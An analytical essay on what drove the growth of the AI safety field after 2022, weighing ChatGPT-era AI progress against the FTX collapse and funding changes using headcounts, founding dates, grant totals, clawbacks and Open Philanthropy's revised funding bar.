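The FTX figure comes from the estate's court filing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The other figures come from the funders' pages: Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

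Open Philanthropy was probably considering the center for its November grant before anyone knew that FTX was in trouble, because a funder rarely investigates a $5 million grant in two or three weeks. Open Philanthropy gives only the month of the award, which could fall on either side of FTX's bankruptcy on the 11th. The collapse probably didn't prompt the grant, though it may have changed its size or timing.

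Effective altruists typically judge what a grant achieves by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who gets a grant and makes a discovery. If another team would have made the discovery anyway, the grant achieved little.

Without the FTX money, the center would probably have started smaller or approached Open Philanthropy sooner. Open Philanthropy liked the work enough to give $5.16 million that November, so it's hard to believe it would have let the center fail for lack of a first grant. By May 2023, the FTX money may have mattered mainly because it had helped the center hire staff in 2022. Any money left was awkward to spend because the estate might ask for it back.

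Losing the November grant would have been more serious. The center would have entered 2023 with little except money that it might have to return, and its staff would have spent the winter looking for donors. Even so, a one-sentence statement takes little money. It mostly takes time from people who know whom to ask and can get a reply, and a much smaller center might have managed it. If not, the Future of Life Institute could have tried, since it had gathered signatures for the pause letter only two months earlier, though it might have had more trouble getting signatures from the heads of the companies it had just asked to pause.

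The April grant probably made little difference to the statement, which came out in May. In October, Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.87 million would fund the center for about a year. At that rate, the November grant would have lasted more than two and a half years. The center's full costs may well have been higher, but it probably had not spent all the money by May. The April grant matters more to what the center could do afterwards. The exit grant came too late to affect the statement.

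Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, the center could have drafted the same statement with the same staff and budget. But it would probably have collected fewer famous names, because those two models had changed the minds of scientists such as Bengio. Donors paid for somebody to organise the statement, and progress in AI made more prominent people willing to sign it.

The same reasoning appears in an old dispute about OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017. Critics within the field say the grant sped up the company that later made ChatGPT, which would mean safety money helped pay for the capability shock. The grant's defenders reply, in Campos and Schiff's account, that OpenAI would have raised the money slightly earlier or from somebody else. That defence raises the question of whether somebody else would also have funded the Center for AI Safety. The two cases differ in degree,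 though, because a company like OpenAI had many more potential backers than a new safety nonprofit did in the winter of 2022.

That October, the bankruptcy estate sought information from the center about FTX's payments and any contracts behind them, a step towards a possible clawback but not yet a demand for repayment. Other nonprofits did pay. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on an official review of the bankruptcy, quotes a finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. These nonprofits worked on many causes besides AI, but the figure suggests that the collapse took away some past grants as well as future ones.

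### How long a delay can be

The delay argument's weakness is that it can explain any result. Its defenders can credit growth in 2023 to grants from 2022, and growth in 2025 to even older grants. The argument is useful only if they say when the old money should have run out.

As a rough estimate from the grants above, most money that donors gave before November 2022 should have run out by the end of 2024, with a few new organisations still benefiting in 2025. A MATS round uses its money within months, the center's exit grant covered about a year, and Horizon took about a year to set up and then placed people for one or two more. A five-year grant from 2022 would last until 2027, but an award like the Berkeley one goes to an established university and can't support hundreds of newcomers elsewhere.

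McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by an average of roughly 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. The grants of 2021 and 2022 can't have paid all the salaries this growth required. If it had been only a delayed effect of those grants, with no new money, the field should have slowed in 2024 and been shrinking by 2025. Delay is still a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from 2023 alone, but it does not explain the later growth.

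Defenders of the money view therefore have to attribute the growth to new money from other donors, companies and governments. Unlike the delay argument, this explanation would be hard to maintain if donors' total giving had stayed down after 2022 while the nonprofits that depended on it kept adding staff. Its defenders would have to abandon it or at least argue that those nonprofits had previously wasted a good deal of money.

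A defender of this view could still point to a slower effect, because grants train people. Someone who learned the subject on a 2022 grant may be working at an AI company in 2026, long after the grant ran out. This surely happens, but it doesn't help decide between the two views, because a student who changed course after trying ChatGPT may also be working at an AI company in 2026, and she may have learned the subject on a grant too.

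## The view that the field was already growing

A third view is that the growth of 2023 doesn't need the kind of special explanation that the capability view and the money view offer. On this account, AI safety already had its main ideas, its first training programmes and a run of increasingly impressive AI systems to worry about by about 2020, and it was growing quickly. It kept growing at much the same pace in 2023, and probably would have done so even if FTX had stayed solvent and OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

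A young field can grow by a steady percentage each year because its members train newcomers. Suppose each researcher brings in one newcomer every four years, by supervising a student or helping to run a course. A field of 100 people then gains 25 in a year, and a field of 400 gains 100, even though each researcher recruits at the same rate. The larger gain looks dramatic on a chart, and someone who sees it just after a famous product launch may well attribute it to the launch.

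Older headcounts fit this view. Stephen McAleese collected several in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a forum post from the autumn of 2022. One came from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who put the number of technical researchers at about 100, up from about 30 in 2017. That is growth of roughly 27% a year, though the figures are so round that the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. One of the post's readers estimated that the MATS training programme had about 31 fellows that summer, a large intake for a field of a few hundred people.

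### AI progress before ChatGPT

In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could often attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. Researchers outside the company were soon using it for safety-related work, so they already had a system to study before ChatGPT. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), an annual review published that October, describes a New York University project that improved GPT-3's summaries with 100 pieces of written human feedback.

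More advances followed in the spring and summer of 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that developers had put too much emphasis on model size and too little on data. Google announced PaLM, the model that shook Hinton, and then Minerva, which solved about half the problems in a standard test of competition mathematics. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions. Two small firms, Midjourney and Stability AI, soon released image generators of similar quality to the public, and Benaich and Hogarth estimated that Stability's cost under $600,000 to train.

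Some people who entered the field in 2023 had presumably decided to join during these months, so the period just before ChatGPT is a poor baseline.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many experts had changed their minds even earlier. In 2016, just under half of those surveyed thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. A later survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defined AI safety more broadly and found 68%. The share was 69% in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which came out three months before ChatGPT. It was 70% a year later, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), so nearly all of the rise came before the launch.

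This counts against the view that ChatGPT converted the experts, but the question is a poor test of that view because it asked whether safety should get more priority than it currently did. If safety research received more attention in 2023 than in 2022, researchers who gave the same answer both times wanted a higher level of priority the second time. Wanting other people to do more safety research is also much easier than changing one's own job.

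Benaich and Hogarth estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs in October 2022, compared with under 100 in the previous year's report. That would mean safety staff at the labs at least tripled before ChatGPT, but the increase may owe more to a change in who was counted than to hiring. Benaich and Hogarth probably counted much more broadly in 2022. State of AI Report (2021) gave fewer than 50 full-time researchers in its summary, and McAleese's 2022 table has only 55 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

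### Stephen McAleese's headcounts

McAleese's own estimates come closest to a consistent series. In 2022 he listed organisations that worked on reducing existential risk from AI and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, author lists, LinkedIn and inquiries to staff. He then added 80 technical people who belonged to none of the listed groups, mostly independent researchers, students and trainees. For the 2025 estimate he used Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites.

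| | 2022 estimate | Total in his 2022 table | 2025 estimate | Total in his 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | 277 (range 99–558) | about 600 | 604 |
| Non-technical | about 100 | 86 (range 41–203) | about 500 | 489 |

The non-technical figures are weaker evidence than the technical ones. They show a fivefold rise in three years, partly because McAleese's second list was much broader than his first. Thirteen organisations on the second list, with 128 of its 489 staff, existed by 2022 but were missing from the non-technical table he made that year. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society in general. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went from 4 people to 25, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 belonged in the count. McAleese offered to lower the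 figure.

For the same reason, part of the roughly 40% annual growth that his totals imply for the whole field reflects changes to his spreadsheet rather than growth in the field itself.

A reader called Ben, who does technical safety research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, made the broader objection that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics and company researchers do safety work without the label, and Ben expected them to outnumber the staff of safety organisations who do other work. He also thought the count was missing Chinese groups. He estimated that his own center had 18 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 10.

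McAleese agreed with the main point. He said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, which left out researchers who split their time between safety and ordinary work on language models. He said he might add an "other" category. Ben answered that some of the missing people worked on safety more or less full-time but didn't describe themselves that way.

Ben's objection weakens the third view more than it weakens the headcount itself. A count that always misses half the field still gives the right growth rate. But ChatGPT may well have had its largest effect on university labs and company teams that had never called their work AI safety. McAleese's method would then miss much of the growth that the capability view predicts, and the field would appear to have stayed on its old path.

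### The forecast for 2025

McAleese published his 2022 estimate, including a forecast, before FTX failed, so it provides a trend that neither shock could have influenced. He assumed that each technical organisation had grown steadily from zero staff at its founding to its 2022 size, added up the headcounts, and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rose by about 28% a year. Extended to 2025, it gave 484 technical FTEs, and he later counted 604.

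Growing from 300 people to 484 in three years takes about 17% growth a year, while growing to 604 takes about 26%. On this comparison, the field ended up 120 people above its prior trend, so something after the autumn of 2022 must have sped up its growth.

The gap is much less certain than it looks, because the curve started too low. It passed through about 200 people in 2022, when McAleese's own estimate was about 300. If he had applied his 28% annual growth rate to those 300 people, he would have predicted about 630 for 2025, slightly more than he found. The field is therefore either well ahead of its trend or a little behind it, depending on whether one uses the curve's level or only its growth rate.

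He also rebuilt the list between the two counts. Matching the names in his tables shows where the 604 people of 2025 worked:

| Type of group | Technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Named in the 2022 technical table | 223 |
| Already existed in 2022 but not named in that table | 143 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 238 |

The groups named in 2022 had 197 people then, so they grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic went from 15 to 40, but others shrank or closed. Some of the 143 people in the middle row may have been among the 80 unaffiliated people in the 2022 count, and McAleese probably missed others in that count. But the 2025 table has no row for unaffiliated people, which makes the growth look smaller.

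Using the 2025 list for both years avoids the problem of changing lists. The groups on it that existed in 2022, including three that have since closed, account for 386 staff. Growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. But this method uses each group's 2025 staff count from the day it was founded, so it leaves out all hiring by existing groups, and the true rate is probably higher.

McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs rests on the same assumption. He told a reader who thought his 2015 figure was too high that the model gives DeepMind 30 safety staff from 2010 onwards. Inflated early numbers make the curve flatter than it should be. The 21% also can't serve as a prior trend, because he fitted it to the years 2010 to 2025. A curve fitted to data that includes the years after ChatGPT will pass close to them whether or not anything changed in 2022.

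Individual entries are uncertain too. An earlier version of the 2025 table listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and McAleese later replaced both rows with a single entry of 30. The 2022 table listed the same group with 4 people.

Even with errors of this size, the headcounts rule out a collapse after FTX and make a sudden doubling of the technical field in 2023 unlikely. But they are too imprecise to show whether growth sped up or slowed down by five or ten percentage points a year, and the three views differ over a change of about that size.

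### New organisations by year

Founding dates avoid some of these problems, since they don't depend on guessing how many people worked somewhere three years ago. Counting them in McAleese's 2025 tables gives:

| Groups founded | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Non-technical | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

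The technical row is the best evidence for the third view. Five technical groups started in the three years to 2020, and 23 started in the next two. Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS all date from 2021, before the Future Fund existed. This part of the field had transformed well before November 2022, and the years after that look like a continuation of the same growth.

The dip in 2023 is what we would expect under the money view. A new nonprofit has no earlier grants to live on, so a loss of funding should reduce foundings before it reduces headcounts. But a drop of four groups is weak evidence. If the underlying rate had been a steady 12 a year, chance alone would typically move the count by three or four in either direction. McAleese also wrongly lists ACS, a Prague research group, among the ten founded in 2023, although it was already in his 2022 table. Correcting that one entry changes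 the counts to 15 in 2022 and 9 in 2023, a fall of six instead of four.

The dip also disappears if one counts staff. The technical groups founded in 2023 had 136 staff by 2025, compared with 122 at those founded in 2022. Fifty of the 136 worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which did not depend on donors. Without it, 2023 would again look like a weak year.

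The non-technical row is evidence against the third view. Non-technical foundings averaged three a year from 2018 to 2022, with no upward trend, and then rose to 7 and 11. Neither chance nor an existing trend explains that rise well. Several of the new organisations are government bodies, including the British and American institutes and the European AI Office, which fits the argument that ChatGPT made politicians take an interest. McAleese also found more than 300 researchers who used the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2025, up from 45 in 2022, though some may only have relabelled work they were already doing.

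Even these counts are small and somewhat imprecise. The 11 non-technical groups listed for 2024 include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000 and is listed again because it turned to advocacy. A list made in 2025 can also easily miss groups that opened and closed before then. Encultured AI, founded in 2022, is in the first technical table but in neither of the later ones. Such omissions make it look as if fewer groups were founded in the earlier years than actually were. But McAleese may also have missed small groups founded in 2024 because they were not yet visible enough.

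Published research gives similarly mixed evidence. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Georgetown University data project ETO, reports that the number of AI safety papers grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, using a very broad definition of safety. But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an "especially big jump in 2023".

### Where the earlier growth came from

The third view is therefore fairly convincing for technical research but rather unconvincing for governance. Even for technical research, it mostly moves the question back a couple of years, because it doesn't explain why 23 technical groups appeared in 2021 and 2022.

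The main arguments about advanced AI were available well before 2020, so they can't easily explain why so many groups started in 2021. People who already accepted the arguments may have been waiting for training, money or a suitable system to work on.

McAleese gave three reasons in his 2022 post for expecting growth to continue. Effective altruist funding had increased significantly over several years, and he thought it would probably keep increasing. He also expected better AI to make the problem seem more urgent, and more realistic systems to make it easier to study. He therefore explained the prior trend by money and capability progress, the two causes that the natural experiment was supposed to separate.

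Someone who accepts this can still hold that November 2022 made little difference to technical research, but they then have to explain why the field didn't slow much when the funding half of McAleese's reasoning failed so soon after he published it. Either other money replaced what the Future Fund would have given, or the technical groups needed less money than he had assumed.

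## How much money was lost, and what replaced it

When FTX failed, the Future Fund had committed roughly $30 million to AI safety. The field's loss could be smaller than that, because some recipients had already received their grants and kept them, though others returned theirs. It could also be several times larger if one counts the money that many in the field had expected Bankman-Fried to give in later years.

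### What the Future Fund gave

In June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million. Projects to expand effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risk and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. By September the fund's reported total had passed $160 million. McAleese estimates from the fund's grants database that AI safety projects got about $32 million between February and August. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* gives a figure of $30 million.

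At that pace the fund would have given the field about $70 million in a full year, while Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave it about $46 million in 2023. The pace might not have lasted, because about $5 million of the AI money came from the open call for applications, which the fund had no immediate plans to repeat.

Unusually, the fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from which they could recommend grants to projects they knew about. Staff checked the recommendations mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and typically approved them within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through this programme, averaging about $180,000 each, compared with about $1.7 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. When the Future Fund closed, researchers with untested ideas lost a quick source of small grants, and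 larger grants from Open Philanthropy to established institutes would not have helped them much.

### Money promised and money expected

Donors often announce a grant at its full value but pay it in instalments, so adding up announced grants can overstate how much recipients received. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. According to Fortune (2022), it received the first instalment in February 2022 and learned in the week FTX failed that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

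The Future Fund's published figures have the same problem, so the $32 million better reflects what the fund agreed to give than what AI safety projects spent.

Expected money is harder to estimate. The fund had talked of giving $100 million to $1 billion in 2022. If AI had kept its 15% share, the field could have expected $15 million to $150 million a year. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, so applicants had some reason to believe the higher figures. A year after the collapse, people who followed effective altruist funding estimated that funding across all causes was several hundred million dollars a year lower than they had expected.

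Those hundreds of millions were never really available, because FTX had been spending its customers' deposits, but people had made plans that relied on the money. Someone who turned down a job in August 2022 because she expected a grant in December was worse off than if the Future Fund had never existed.

A test of whether money drives growth depends heavily on the baseline. The field received nothing from the Future Fund in 2021 or 2023, so compared with 2021, it had gone back to its older donors after one unusual year. But it had also lost a funder that, given what people had been expecting for 2023, might have matched or outspent Open Philanthropy that year.

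### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was the $500 million it spent in 2021 on a stake in Anthropic, then a little-known company that former OpenAI staff had recently founded. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Almost all of that was the purchase of Anthropic shares, so counting the whole $530 million as lost AI safety funding overstates the loss by a factor of more than 15.

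When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested in it. Unlike a charity that had received a grant, Anthropic had given FTX shares in exchange, so the estate could raise money by selling the shares to new investors instead of seeking a clawback.

A Delaware court approved plans to sell FTX's Anthropic stake in February 2024. FTX attributed the shares' higher price to "the increased interest in AI and large language models", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In March the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers, including an Abu Dhabi investment company that paid $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that the estate sold the other 15 million shares about two months later at $30 each.

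The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The money went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so the boom that followed ChatGPT helped victims of the collapse, but none of this gain reached AI safety organisations.

The Anthropic shares are now worth far more. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would value the company at up to $1.4 trillion. She attributes the whole $1.34 billion purchase to Jane Street, a trading firm, but Jane Street paid only about $100 million, according to The Block's figures.

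HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* values FTX's original investment in Anthropic at $35 billion, after allowing for shares issued since. Bankman-Fried still argues that FTX had enough resources to avoid bankruptcy. The judge at his trial compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. But the stake does make it harder to imagine what would have happened if FTX had stayed solvent, because Bankman-Fried might by now have been a much larger donor than anybody predicted in 2022.

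It is also unclear how much of the original $500 million should count as AI safety funding. Anthropic does safety research, but it also trains and sells some of the most capable AI models. McAleese counted only 15 technical safety researchers there in 2022, and they can't have cost more than a small part of that sum. The totals below therefore exclude the stake.

### Grantees who lost money or gave it back

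*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) found that some researchers at leading universities never received money the Future Fund had promised, while others were trying to return grants before anyone could order them to. CryptoRank, a website that relayed the same Reuters investigation, reported that at least 20 researchers at universities such as Princeton, Brown and Cambridge had been awarded more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had received more than $13 million in total. These figures cover all the fund's causes, not only AI.

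One of them, Korbinian Kettnaker, was doing a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He told Reuters he had to drop out when his funding fell through. A headcount of AI safety organisations would miss a case like his, since he was a student who had not yet joined one.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, received a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation. In a statement preserved on Longterm Wiki, the center wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return all of it.

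McAleese leaves out grants made after 1 August 2022 because many recipients had to repay them. Stanford University also decided to return earlier gifts, which it had received between November 2021 and May 2022. FTX's advisers put these at about $5.5 million, and a spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2023) said they were largely for pandemic prevention and research.

Effective Ventures, the British organisation that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million (Batycka, *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation*). This is the largest known repayment by a charity close to the field. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They pursued the largest first and decided the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. A student with a $20,000 grant therefore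 faced much less risk of a legal demand than an institution did, but could not have known this in the winter of 2022.

Nobody seems to have published a total for AI safety clawbacks. The Alignment Research Center's $1.25 million and the $6.5 million that the estate asked the Center for AI Safety about together equal about a quarter of the fund's AI grants, although some of the $6.5 million may not be included in McAleese's total. Clawbacks can make replacement funding look more generous than it is. If a nonprofit returns $1 million to the estate and Open Philanthropy replaces it, the records show $2 million of grants for $1 million of work.

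### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and was the obvious funder for stranded grantees to approach. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking, announced a pause on most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) said that Open Philanthropy would honour existing commitments and still make some urgent grants, particularly small ones. A few days later, it invited applications from people the Future Fund had left without money, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors.

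FTX's collapse was one reason Karnofsky expected to raise Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the lowest value for money at which it would still make a grant. Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, though Karnofsky said Meta was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth than some people assumed. The number of people seeking longtermist grants and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were both growing, so the bar would have gone up somewhat even if FTX had survived.

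Readers of the announcement disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should help. One, who signed as Jakob, wanted it to spend considerably more over the following year. He argued that the projects that had lost their funding had already been vetted and started work, and that future founders would notice if the community let these projects fail. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had applied a lower standard when it approved them because money was plentiful. He preferred three-month exit grants for the weaker ones.

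The pause lasted about seven weeks. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, describes how Open Philanthropy set its new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. For any two grants, the one they would choose if they could make only one ranked higher. Large grants could be split, since the first $1 million given to a project may do more good than the second.
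2. Karnofsky's team estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist capital to last between 20 and 50 years. With a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and 5.5% would use it up in 50.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and checked what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
4. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

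About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months, by dollars, would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of how much would pass the new bar.

Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to be "flat or up" in the coming years, so this did not mean that Open Philanthropy planned to cut its spending by 45%. Suppose it had spent $100 million on the ranked grants and had another $100 million to spend. Grants like the best $55 million would pass again, leaving $45 million for projects better than the rest, including some that the Future Fund used to support. Open Philanthropy's total spending would stay the same and so not reflect the shock, but some of its weaker grantees would lose their funding because a different donor had failed.

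So a good part of the loss probably fell on people who had never received money from FTX. The figures can't show how large that part was in AI safety, because they combine AI with biosecurity and effective altruism, and because the bar also rose for the other reasons Karnofsky gave.

Open Philanthropy could have afforded to replace more of the lost grants. Under the new policy, it could have roughly doubled its longtermist spending before reaching a rate that would use up its capital in about 20 years. It chose to keep money for later because it expected good projects to multiply over the next few years. The choice was defensible given how much the field has grown since, but it meant that some projects Open Philanthropy had the money to save closed in 2023.

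### The totals before and after

The table roughly compares AI safety grants before and after the collapse, in millions of dollars, using McAleese's estimates. These cover work on the risks of advanced AI and leave out subjects such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. The first column gives averages because he reports running totals for the older funders.

| Funder | Average year before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
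|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 48 (2017–2022) | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6 (2019–2022) | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 (2017–2022) | 4.3 | 4 |
| Future Fund | 32 (2022 only) | 0 | 0 |
| US National Science Foundation programme | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI's grants | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | no estimate | no estimate | 5 |
| Frontier Model Forum fund | 0 | 0 | 3 |
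| Manifund and others | no estimate | no estimate | 2.5 |

The three older funders gave about $80 million in 2023 and almost exactly the same amount in 2024. Some of this money is counted twice, because Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023 and also contributed to the National Science Foundation programme.

The averages are a poor guide to 2021 and 2022, when Open Philanthropy was probably giving more than in its early years. McAleese projected in July 2023 that the main effective altruist funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. If the $80 million for 2023 was 30% below the 2022 total, they gave about $115 million in 2022, and the fall was about $35 million. The Future Fund had given $32 million, so this would mean that the other funders' combined giving stayed about the same. This inference relies heavily on a single projection,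 and other people who studied the figures at the time thought that projection underestimated what Open Philanthropy would give.

The clearest increase came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. It gave about $18 million to all its causes in 2022, then about $30 million to AI safety alone in 2023. Its AI safety funding therefore rose by at least $12 million, more than a third of what the Future Fund had committed to the field. Tallinn may have given more because other money had vanished, because AI was advancing quickly, or both. His fund's AI grants fell by more than half in 2024, so organisations could not treat the 2023 money as a permanent replacement.

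### New money from governments and firms

The decisions below brought in money from outside the field's usual donors. Their dates help to show which of them ChatGPT could have prompted.

| Date | Decision | Amount | Could ChatGPT have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain's research funding agency announces money for doctoral centres in AI | £117 million | Almost certainly not |
| For 2023 and 2024 | The National Science Foundation funds research on safe machine learning | $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Perhaps not |
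| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces a taskforce on foundation models | £100 million | Yes |
| 25 October 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum announces an AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Yes |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI announces grants for technical safety research | $10 million | Yes |

The doctoral centres were to train at least 500 students, but safety was only one part of a call that also covered uses of AI in health, farming and defence. The National Science Foundation programme was much closer to the field's own work. It covered systems that meet conditions their designers never tested, and methods for working out what happens inside a model. A public agency doesn't usually design a programme with an outside donor in a few weeks, so the agency and the donor had probably been discussing it before ChatGPT came out.

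The British government's £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT, was by far the largest of the later funding decisions. The government announced the money less than six weeks after the release of GPT-4. It was worth about $125 million at the time, more than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave the field in 2023. But the government did not plan to spend it all that year, and the taskforce's work went beyond the dangers of advanced AI.

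The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members were then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its fund was for testing the most capable models, and the companies announced it a week before the Bletchley summit, so they may have wanted something to show the governments there. OpenAI's programme was open to academics, graduate students and nonprofits, and paid for research on questions such as how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves.

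The last three decisions committed roughly $145 million, more than four times what the Future Fund had agreed to give AI safety. Very little of this could help the people who had lost their funding from the Future Fund. Someone who lost a grant to study AI forecasting in December 2022 could not apply to a taskforce that did not exist until April 2023, and the taskforce was then hiring people to test models. By the end of 2023 the field may well have had more money than it would have had with the Future Fund and without ChatGPT, but the money came from different sources and much of it went to different people.

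Companies also paid their own safety researchers, and these payments don't appear in any grant database. McAleese estimated what OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller British firm, would have to spend on their safety teams if they were nonprofits. He multiplied the number of researchers by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The companies had been paying most of these salaries before the Future Fund closed, so their money did not replace the fund's, even though his figures for the two happen to match.

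### Signs of scarcity in 2023

The clearest complaints that AI safety was short of money came after the first months of 2023, when a shortage caused by the loss of the Future Fund should have been worst. In July, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects to fund, but that within the past month or two they had come to lack money instead. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with $5 million to give away, received around 600 applications, and another new network received about 500.

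The delay is easier to explain if the shortage came partly from a rise in applications. Suppose donors can fund 50 projects and 60 good ones apply. If one donor fails and the rest can fund only 40, 20 good projects go without. If a popular chatbot then doubles the number of good applications to 120, 80 go without, even though funding has not fallen further. The summer's complaints fit this second stage better than the first, although Open Philanthropy's pause and the grants already under way could also have hidden the shortage for some months.

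In September, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers reported a gap of $450,000 a month over the next six months, or $2.7 million in total. FTX was not the direct cause. Open Philanthropy and the fund had decided to become more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy stopped supporting it directly and offered to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. The gap was small compared with the Future Fund's AI grants, but it mattered a good deal to applicants because the Long-Term Future Fund was one of the few places left where an individual could ask for $25,000.

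Mentors and grant evaluators also seem to have been scarce. MATS, the training programme, had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 round and accepted about 60. McAleese thought the round cost less than $1 million, so he doubted that money limited it and suspected a shortage of experienced mentors. In September, Ajeya Cotra said she was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, and that its AI teams could not evaluate every plausible proposal. Some grant applications in 2023 may have been rejected because nobody had time to read them properly.

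### From 2024 to 2026

The new money came more slowly than some people had hoped. A reader of McAleese's funding estimates predicted $189 million for 2024, including $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute. McAleese later counted $111 million. His count left out the British taskforce and the companies' own teams, but even without the $50 million predicted for them, the shortfall was nearly $30 million. Open Philanthropy gave $16 million less than predicted, and the institute gave about $5 million in total.

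The field also still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that organisations in those areas faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million but gave more than $19 million because it found so many good applicants. Two years after FTX collapsed, a policy change at one foundation could cause some grantees much the same trouble as the collapse had.

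Funding then grew very quickly. A 2026 survey of funders in the field gives these figures for the largest ones, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

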